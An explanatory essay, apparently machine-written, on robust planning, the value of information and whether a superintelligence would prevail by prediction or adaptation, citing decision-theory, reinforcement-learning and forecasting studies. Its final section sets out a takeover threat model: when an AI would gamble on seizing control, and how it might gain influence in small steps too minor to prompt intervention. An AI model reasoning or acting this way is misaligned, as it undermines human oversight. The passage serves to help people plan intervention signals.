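This rule still requires an estimate of how quickly the agent will learn. An agent that wrongly believed $h$ was 20%, and never revised that belief, would not guess until only two rounds were left. If $h$ were really 1%, it would lose little by this mistake, because it would still earn about 37. But if there were nothing to learn, it would earn an average of 0.5 instead of 25.

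## Whether more computing closes the gap to a plan made with foresight

The agent at the junction with four exits can't find the right one by thinking harder, because it lacks a piece of information. But a planner may also do badly because it has missed a good option. The town that needed a sea wall might have had no design for one that could be raised later, because no engineer had thought of it, and more computing could have solved that problem.

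The gap between a plan and the clairvoyant's result therefore has two parts. The search part is what the planner loses because better plans exist that nobody has found. The information part is what the best possible plan still loses because nobody knows the future yet. If the planner knows the plans in $A$, and $A^*$ contains every feasible plan, the gap in expected cost is

$$\underbrace{\min_{a\in A}E[C(a,s)]-\min_{a\in A^*}E[C(a,s)]}_{\text{search}}+\underbrace{\min_{a\in A^*}E[C(a,s)]-E\Bigl[\min_{a\in A^*}C(a,s)\Bigr]}_{\text{information}}.$$

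The usual name for the information part is the value of perfect information.

### What a new design is worth

Suppose the three rises in sea level are equally likely. The table shows the town's lowest expected cost, in millions, as it learns of more plans.

| Plans the town knows | No forecast | Perfect forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high walls | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
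| The same and the raisable wall | 38.3 | 31.7 | 6.7 |
| The same and abandoning the waterfront | 38.3 | 21.7 | 16.7 |

Inventing the raisable wall saves the town 11.7, although the town learns nothing new about the sea. That is 70% of what a perfect forecast would have saved when the town knew only the low and high walls. Once the raisable wall is an option, a perfect forecast would save only another 6.7. More computing can therefore reduce the information part of the gap indirectly, by finding plans that suit many futures, but it can't eliminate that part unless it finds one plan that is at least as good as all the others in every future.

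A new plan can also increase the information part. Abandoning the waterfront costs 120 if the rise is low or medium, but only 20 if it is high. The town would never do this without a forecast, but a clairvoyant would do it before a high rise, so adding this plan makes the forecast worth 16.7 again. Even the raisable wall can have this effect under other odds. If the chances are 75% low, 20% medium and 5% high, the town builds the low wall whether or not it could build a raisable one, but having that option increases the value of a forecast from 2.5 to 3.5. Finding more plans never raises the town's lowest expected cost, but it can lower the clairvoyant's expected cost by more.

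### Why good robust policies are hard to find

The town can compare its walls by hand, but a robot needs a policy that covers every situation it may meet. Finding the policy with the best worst-case result is in general NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues that even calculating the worst-case result of a single policy can be this hard.

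An agent moves around a network of places and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting point. It makes no decisions, and the probability that it takes each road is uncertain. The only constraints are that the probabilities of leaving each place by its various roads add up to 1, and so do the probabilities of arriving at each place. If the roads allow it, the worst case is a tour that visits every other place once before returning. With ten places and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case score is about 1.54 if such a tour exists and higher if it doesn't. Anyone who could always calculate this score quickly could therefore also quickly tell whether any network has such a tour, which is a famously hard problem.

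The trouble is that the probabilities at one place restrict those at another. Most practical methods assume that this doesn't happen, a condition called rectangularity: what is possible in one state doesn't depend on what happens in any other. If $\mathcal P_s$ is the set of possible transitions out of state $s$, and these sets are convex and closed, the best guaranteed value $v(s)$ satisfies

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_{a}\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

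A computer can start with any guess for $v$, calculate the right-hand side for each state separately, and repeat with the results as the new guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so when $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of it.

This assumption can make a plan too pessimistic. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a shop sells ice cream, which earns 1 in a dry summer and nothing in a wet one. It can also sell umbrellas, and a full stock of them earns 1 in a wet summer and loses 1 in a dry one. With half that stock, the shop earns 0.5 in either summer. But a rectangular calculation combines a wet summer for the ice cream with a dry one for the umbrellas. Under that calculation, the best plan is to stock no umbrellas, which guarantees earnings of only 0.

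Researchers have found ways around some of these difficulties. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the rectangular calculation gives the right answer for certain problems in which a few common factors drive all the uncertainty. Li and colleagues train on models drawn at random from around the best estimate, rather than searching for the worst model, and adjust how complex the policy may be. Their method beat several robust methods on simulated robots, though a random sample can miss the worst model.

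### Better policies from the same information

A planner who cares only about the worst case can still gain from memory, provided that what it doesn't know stays fixed. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent chooses between two actions at every second step. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best rule without memory tosses a coin each time and earns 2.37 on average. A rule that tosses a coin once, then repeats the action if it worked and switches if it didn't, earns 4.29. An agent that knew the right action would earn 4.74.

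Searching among rules with memory therefore closes 81% of the gap. The remaining 0.45 is the expected loss on the first choice, and no amount of computing can remove it.

Some improvements give up nothing in any possible world. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trying to reach a state with a reward. One action gets it there with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. A standard robust method compares the actions by their worst case, where $\xi$ is 0 and neither works, so it ranks them equally and may recommend the weaker one. If $\xi$ is 10%, that choice earns about 1.4 instead of 2.5. The paper breaks such ties by choosing a policy that no other policy can beat in some worlds without doing worse in others. Finding it takes only slightly more computing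 than the standard method.

In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) search for several policies in advance, each suited to different conditions, and let the system choose among them as it gathers evidence. Their simplest example is a machine with an unknown amount of slip $p$, between 0 and 1. A setting $c$ works with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. With the best single setting, 1/2, the probability of success can be as much as 1/4 below that of the ideal setting. Choosing the best of 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces the largest shortfall to 1/16. Two settings, 1/4 and 3/4, would do equally well, so deciding which policies to include is also a search problem.

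Even under a rectangular assumption, no known method can quickly check whether a given portfolio meets a regret target in every case. Engelen and colleagues therefore approximated a solution by dividing the possible conditions into 100 cells, computing the best policy for the middle of each, and grouping policies with similar strengths and weaknesses. In a simulated data centre with uncertain cooling, the largest regret they found fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. The potential gain was small, though, because scores could reach 2,080 and even the single policy lost less than 1% of that.

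These regrets also assume that the system already knows which policy to use. When it chose among ten by trial and error, it identified the best one only about half the time after 10,000 runs of 100 steps each, though its choice was usually almost as good. A larger portfolio thus reduces the search part of the gap, but the system needs more evidence to choose well from it.

### A cancer treatment that lost little by being robust

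The clearest recent example of a robust strategy that gives up little performance comes from a simulation of prostate cancer. The drug abiraterone suppresses some cancer cells but not others, so continuous treatment removes the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones free to grow. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug so that the sensitive cells recover and compete with the resistant ones. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, doctors paused treatment when PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, fell below half its starting value, and resumed it when PSA returned to that starting value. The median time before the cancer progressed was more than twice as long as in a comparison group on continuous treatment.

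Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, looked for a better rule. In their model, $S$ and $R$ are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, and $u$ is 1 during treatment and 0 during a break:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=r_S S\left(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-0.95u)}\right),\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=r_R R\left(1-\frac{6S+R}{\kappa}\right).$$

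The drug cuts by 95% the number of sensitive cells the body can support. Each sensitive cell holds back the resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would.

An earlier study had fitted this model to the PSA records of 32 patients. Xie and colleagues used it to simulate patients and trained policies with memory to decide each month whether to treat, based on PSA but not cell counts. They trained one policy only on the fitted model. They trained the robust policy against a simulated opponent that could change the strength of competition and the growth rates in about a quarter of the months. In the other months, these values varied at random.

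The table shows the average number of months before the tumour grew to 20% above its starting size, out of a maximum of 65.

| Treatment | Model correct | Values vary at random | Opponent acts in 25% of months | Opponent acts every month | PSA errors of up to about 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for the fitted model | 50.4 | 45.7 | 39.1 | 17.5 | 33.0 |
| Robust policy | 48.8 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 23.3 | 38.7 |
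| Rule from the pilot trial | 29.6 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 11.7 | 16.5 |
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 12.7 | 15.8 |

If the model is right, search alone adds about 21 months to the result of the trial's rule. The learned policy uses the same blood tests as the rule and treats in nearly the same share of months (30% against 29%), but it divides the treatment into about 13 short courses instead of six.

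Compared with the policy for the fitted model, the robust policy loses 1.6 months, or 3%, when the model is correct, and gains 7.6 months when the values vary at random. On these averages, a doctor should therefore prefer the robust policy if there is more than a 17% chance that the values vary. The random variation made the cancer slightly easier to control on average, which improved the robust policy's results, but the policy for the fitted model did worse because it depended too closely on one set of values.

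Training a policy to cope with inaccurate PSA readings led to a larger loss, 4.4 months when the readings were exact. When the readings contained errors, that policy lasted 44.5 months, about six months longer than the policy trained for changes in the disease. Outside medicine, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, found that in busy markets robustness helped a trader who quotes prices to buyers and sellers. In thinly traded markets, too much robustness could reduce profits because the trader missed too many deals.

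Xie and colleagues tested the policies in variations of one tumour model, not in patients. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than even a small trial could provide.

### Practice on billions of tasks

More computing can also let an agent practise in many more environments. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), trained in a virtual world where each task combined a landscape with a game. The agent had several attempts at each task and often had to discover the rules by experiment. It improved with practice on more than 80% of new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

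The agent's scores rose with the size of its neural network, the length of its memory and the number of training tasks. Increasing the number of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion helped the larger of two networks more. A bigger network also raised scores more when the agent had several attempts, and so more evidence to work with, than when it had only one.

Learning to adapt didn't measurably hurt the agent's first attempt, on which it did as well as an agent trained only for single attempts. When both trained from scratch, a network with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. The larger network overtook the smaller one only when it started out by imitating a smaller trained agent.

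*Vintix II* (2026) extends this approach with a model that adapts to new tasks and altered conditions without retraining, across many kinds of control problem. It adapts substantially better than earlier models.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured which kind of variety helps language-model agents most. They defined error as the negative logarithm of the success rate, and found that the part training could remove shrank roughly as

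$$D^{-\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the amount of one kind of data. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.44 for different worlds (such as separate apps or websites), about 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts at the same task. At those rates, halving the removable error would take about five times as many worlds or more than 500 times as many attempts. He and colleagues put more trust in the ranking than in the exact values. When there were few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement.

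Variety in training also has to be of the right kind. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training in more scenes with the same object raised a robot's success in new scenes by up to 36.5 percentage points. With new objects, performance fell below that of the original policy, although it recovered under one of the two training methods as the number of scenes grew. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, warns of diminishing returns from simply adding more varied environments.

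### When every simulation is wrong in the same way

Suppose each simulation's result is off by a random error of typical size $\sigma$, and all of them share a further error of typical size $\tau$. The average of $n$ simulations is then typically off by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\tau^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 10 and $\tau$ is 3, the error is 3.16 with 100 simulations and 3.00 with 10,000. Running more would be almost useless, because the error can't fall below $\tau$.

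A theorem by Xie and colleagues shows how simulating more patients improves a policy. Under some conditions, the loss from training on only $N$ virtual patients, each described by four numbers, shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many patients. But the theorem compares the policy with the best one for the population that the simulator draws from. It doesn't cover the difference between those patients and real ones, who may, for example, develop forms of resistance that the model leaves out.

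Even the definition of success can be a shared error. When Xie and colleagues counted progression only if the tumour grew during treatment, time to progression was 52.6 months under the trial's rule. It was 53.8 months under both the policy trained with that definition and a rule that withheld the drug whenever the protocol allowed. The learned policy's large advantage had almost disappeared, and simulating more virtual patients could not have shown which definition was right.

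The Adaptive Agent had a similar weakness. It failed a task that people could solve by using one object to move another, which was extremely rare in its training world. More training tasks of the usual kind would probably not have helped much, but tasks designed to require tools might have.

Generated training data can spread a shared error further. He and colleagues replaced real data with generated data while keeping the total amount fixed. Agents' success fell 5% below its level with real data alone when there were about 9.4 generated environments for every real one, 3.4 generated tasks for every real one, or 1.4 generated recordings of attempts for every real one. He and colleagues suggest that generated environments do the least harm because they are programs, which a computer checks whenever they run. Recorded attempts come from the model itself and repeat its biases.

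Finding a shared error takes evidence from outside the simulator, and computing can help decide which evidence to collect. With the three walls and equal chances, a perfect forecast was worth 6.7 to the town. A study would be worth 5 if it showed only whether the rise would be high, and 1.7 if it showed only whether the rise would be low. A study that showed only whether the rise would be medium would be worth nothing, because the town would build the raisable wall either way.

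## Would a superintelligence win by robust planning or by prediction?

The town can't use computation alone to work out how far the sea will rise. People who worry about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, sometimes assume it would avoid this problem by foreseeing events nobody else could. Others think it would be nearly as uncertain about the distant future as people are, so its advantage would have to come from coping better with surprises. Which view is right matters to anyone who might have to compete with such a system, because some of these advantages are much easier to copy than others.

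### A ceiling on prediction

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, argue that physics limits how well any intelligence can predict some things. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error of $\delta$ and errors grow at a rate $\lambda$, it stays within a tolerance $\Delta$ for about

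$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Because of the logarithm, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten days. Precision also has a physical limit, since nobody can remove uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when the historical record for the same place is a better guide.

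Heninger and Johnson don't claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. Forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its exact course, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. According to the paper, where neurons behave chaotically, even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. An AI therefore couldn't find the perfect thing to say to someone by testing sentences on a simulated copy. It could still use rules of thumb about people, which work well enough for good salespeople.

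### The AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman reach a broader conclusion from a similar premise. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, and that someone may build AI that plans over years. But they compare such an AI with people who have their own AI tools, rather than with people as they are today.

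They imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. In both, the AI engineers produce work that someone can check when it is finished, such as software. The AI chief executive would add a strategy that nobody could evaluate until it had played out.

Barak and Edelman doubt that this would help much. Forecasting errors grow with the time horizon until even the most sophisticated methods do no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence therefore helps most on questions that are neither easy nor impossible to predict. They expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

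Their evidence about people comes from the scores of Swedish men in cognitive tests for the army.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
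| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of cognitive test scores, about three standard deviations above average. Firms pay chief executives very well, so they would presumably hire cleverer ones if that helped.

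The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, and those at the largest firms score almost the same as lawyers, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence matters less as decisions get bigger. Doctors' high scores may partly reflect the exams that medical schools use to choose students. AI Impacts adds that if firms must trade some intelligence for other useful qualities, such as charisma, their leaders would score lower even if intelligence were valuable. No comparison among people can show what an intelligence far above the human range would achieve.

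### Doing without the forecast

AI Impacts accepts part of Barak and Edelman's argument but thinks they are probably wrong that people with narrower AI tools could keep up. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is difficult. Extra intelligence helps less in a chaotic system, but it can still help. People are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

A small advantage can be decisive if an agent can use it often enough. An AI that wins 55% of its bets at even odds is hardly better off than a coin-tosser on a single bet, but over 1,000 independent bets it has about a 99.9% chance of winning more than it loses. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay commented that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that people couldn't match, while the essay's conclusion requires that no such strategy exist.

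Other critics object that an agent can often control what it can't predict. AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, where nobody can predict the ball well enough to plan beyond a few bounces. This doesn't limit how high experts can score, because they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that brings it back, and avoid the part of the table where it bounces unpredictably.

Someone balancing a stick on their palm does much the same. Suppose the stick's tilt doubles every fifth of a second if left alone. In two seconds, a tilt of a hundredth of a degree becomes about ten degrees, so predicting where the stick will be requires extremely precise measurement. But a person who corrects it every fifth of a second only has to handle one doubling at a time. If a machine corrects it a hundred times a second, the tilt grows by about 3.5% between corrections, and a very simple rule can keep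 the stick upright.

Control works only if the controller can reach the system and push it hard enough. Nobody has the power to hold a hurricane in place, and a rival company will resist attempts to control it. Control therefore relies on speed and power instead of foresight, and an agent without that speed and power still needs foresight.

The argument from chaos may also be too strong. Chaos limits human planning as well, yet people plan successfully, so its existence doesn't show that a superintelligence could do no better. Whether it could depends on how much useful regularity people have not yet found. If they had found nearly all of it, science and engineering would be almost finished, which few people believe.

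### When short forecasts are enough

Even when a planner has to forecast, it may not need to see far ahead. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, studied a decision-maker who follows a moving target, such as a firm that adjusts its output as prices change. The firm starts each period with its previous output $x$, chooses a new output $y$, and then finds out which output $\theta$ would have been best. Its loss for the period is

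$$\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2+\tfrac12\alpha(y-x)^2.$$

The first term is the cost of producing the wrong amount, and the second is the cost of changing output. Because the change is squared, sudden adjustments cost much more than gradual ones. If $\alpha$ is 3, changing output by 10 units at once costs 150, while ten changes of 1 unit cost 15 in total. Early warnings ought to be valuable because they allow more gradual changes.

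The firm's best rule is a weighted average of its previous output and its current estimates $\mu_t$ of the best output $t$ periods ahead:

$$y=ax+\sum_{t\ge 0}b_t\,\mu_t.$$

If $\alpha$ is 3 and the firm discounts each period by 5%, their formulas give a weight of 58% to the previous output, 19% to the estimate for the current period, 11% to the estimate for the next and 6% to the one after. The estimates for all periods ten or more steps away get about 0.1% combined. Yet in the 2018 draft of the article, Millner and Heyen treat 3 as a fairly high cost of adjustment.

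Millner and Heyen also asked which forecasts the firm would most like to be accurate. If it values each forecast separately, the long-range ones can seem most valuable, because the distant future is more uncertain and an early warning allows gradual change. But the firm will receive new forecasts of the same period as that period approaches. To account for this, they gave the firm a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among all its forecasts. In their examples, the firm put most of the accuracy into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even when adjustment was very costly.

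The result depends on several assumptions. The firm can adjust in every period, so the model doesn't cover decisions made only once. Producing too much costs the same as producing too little, which isn't true of a sea wall, where building a metre too low is usually worse than a metre too high. What the firm learns about one period doesn't help it predict the others. The firm also can't influence the conditions it faces, which is why Millner and Heyen think the model suits a town adapting to climate change, but not the world's efforts to limit it.

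A superintelligence powerful enough to worry about would probably violate the last condition. Where the model does apply, it weakens both sides of the dispute. If short-range forecasts provide most of the benefit of forecasting, a limit on long-range prediction wouldn't hold a superintelligence back much, but people with good short-range forecasts would get most of that benefit too.

### Which advantages people could share

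Robust planning might favour a superintelligence because it could test plans against more futures, but this mainly takes computing, which people can buy. More testing also stops helping once the simulations all share the same error, and adding more opinions can make a forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between AI bots and professional forecasters on the website Metaculus, in which a score of 0 would have been a draw. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

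A wealthier planner's larger reserves can be worth more than a rival's greater skill. If each attempt at a project has a 30% chance of success, a planner with the reserves for four independent attempts has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. A more intelligent rival who doubles the chance of success per attempt, but has the reserves for only one, has a 60% chance. A new AI system would start with far smaller reserves than governments and large companies have. It would have good reason to acquire more, since reserves are useful for almost any goal, but it might not be able to.

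Noticing signals sooner depends on speed, so people could fall behind if they insist on making every decision themselves. Spotting a trend a month late would hardly matter for a flood barrier that takes 30 years to plan and build, but even a short delay could be decisive in a cyberattack that is over in minutes. People could leave the response to automated defences, and Barak and Edelman hope that AI tools will help make important software provably secure. But the more decisions people hand over to keep up, the more their side resembles the firm that AI runs by itself.

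Inventing new options depends most directly on intelligence. A superintelligence might think of something no engineer had considered that is as useful as the raisable wall, or find a move outside the accepted rules, as a pinball player could by opening the machine. People can copy many inventions once they see them. Barak and Edelman point out that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, and that undergraduates can learn the quantum mechanics that took generations of scientists to discover. But the ability to copy helps much less against an opponent who keeps an invention secret until it is too late to respond. People would then need AI tools that could find the same idea independently.

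### Choosing experiments

A planner can also gain by learning more from each experiment, and AI can now do this better than human experts on some problems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 AI models and 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The models and experts proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt was limited to five days and 40 hours of computing on one chip.

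Jaffe and Sherburn compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with the best expert attempt on each problem. The model typically needed about 43% as much computing to reach the same score, which makes it 2.3 times as efficient, though the margin of error on that figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has risen more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

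The models mostly combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have required one. Hall and Myers (2026) note in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that AI is meanwhile solving extremely difficult open problems in mathematics.

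Prediction was part of the skill, because a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance which results should make it stop, much as the founders with scientific training did. It was 1.38 times as efficient as before, though the margin of error (0.86 to 2.18) is too wide to rule out chance.

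The advantage may depend on having a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop could be chance because there were only four problems, and the comparison is uneven because the experts always had the score. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated an experiment.

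Results from other fields are mixed. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real biology projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. These criteria were based on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent with a better idea could have lost marks. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but hadn't used it.

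Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Models currently seem better at pursuing a question than at choosing one, and a strategist has to do both.

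People can share in these gains by using the same models. TasteVal can't show how far that would close the gap, because its experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. It therefore doesn't make the comparison that Barak and Edelman care about, which is between AI and people who have AI tools.

Much would depend on how recent people's tools were. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a model six months newer than its rival would be about four times as efficient, though given the trend's margin of error the figure could be anywhere from 2.3 to 12.

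The problems in TasteVal also don't react to the researcher, whereas a company's rivals change their plans when the company changes its own. And a company can't repeat a decade with a different strategy to find out which was better.

### Decisions that still need a forecast

Better experiments, new options and faster corrections therefore seem more likely to provide an advantage than forecasting years ahead. But a planner with all three still has to forecast some things, and AI has become very good at ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute had to adjust them statistically.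 *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this old baseline.

The Metaculus contest used current human forecasts and had a similar result. The ten professionals' lead over the ten best bots fell from about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a lead small enough that it could easily be chance. Four professionals still did better than every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament in August.

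Planners need to forecast what would happen if they took a particular action, which is harder than ordinary forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer can mislead a planner. Towns with high sea walls may flood more often than others because people build high walls where the sea is dangerous, and a forecaster who knew only that these towns flood more often would advise against building a wall. The institute is now testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

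Choosing which futures to test also takes forecasting, and good forecasters can be badly wrong. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A planner with the same forecast could still have been ready by preparing for that future instead of leaving it off the list as too unlikely.

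As with crash hedges, a planner can profit from buying options only by valuing them better than the seller does, and there is little sign yet that AI forecasters can do this reliably. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for some of its questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 11 reliably beat that price. Matching the price gives a buyer no advantage, because the seller already knows it.

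Forecasts matter most when a planner gets only one chance, as in the example of the two locked doors. An AI that tried to take control from people might get only one chance if they would shut it down after a failed attempt. Suppose it could expect to achieve 40% of what it wanted by cooperating, all of it if the attempt succeeded, and none of it if the attempt failed. It should then try only if its chance of success is above 40%. To estimate that chance, it would have to predict how many different people and institutions would react. Barak and Edelman expect even a superintelligence to make this kind of forecast badly. An AI with almost nothing to gain from cooperating might try at much lower odds.

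It might also avoid the gamble by gaining influence in small steps, each of which it could reverse if people objected. It would then adjust often and have little need for long forecasts, as in the situation Millner and Heyen describe. Every step would give people a chance to notice, but perhaps no single step would seem serious enough to act on. People would do better to decide in advance what signal should make them intervene, as flood planners do, and to allow for the time intervening would take.
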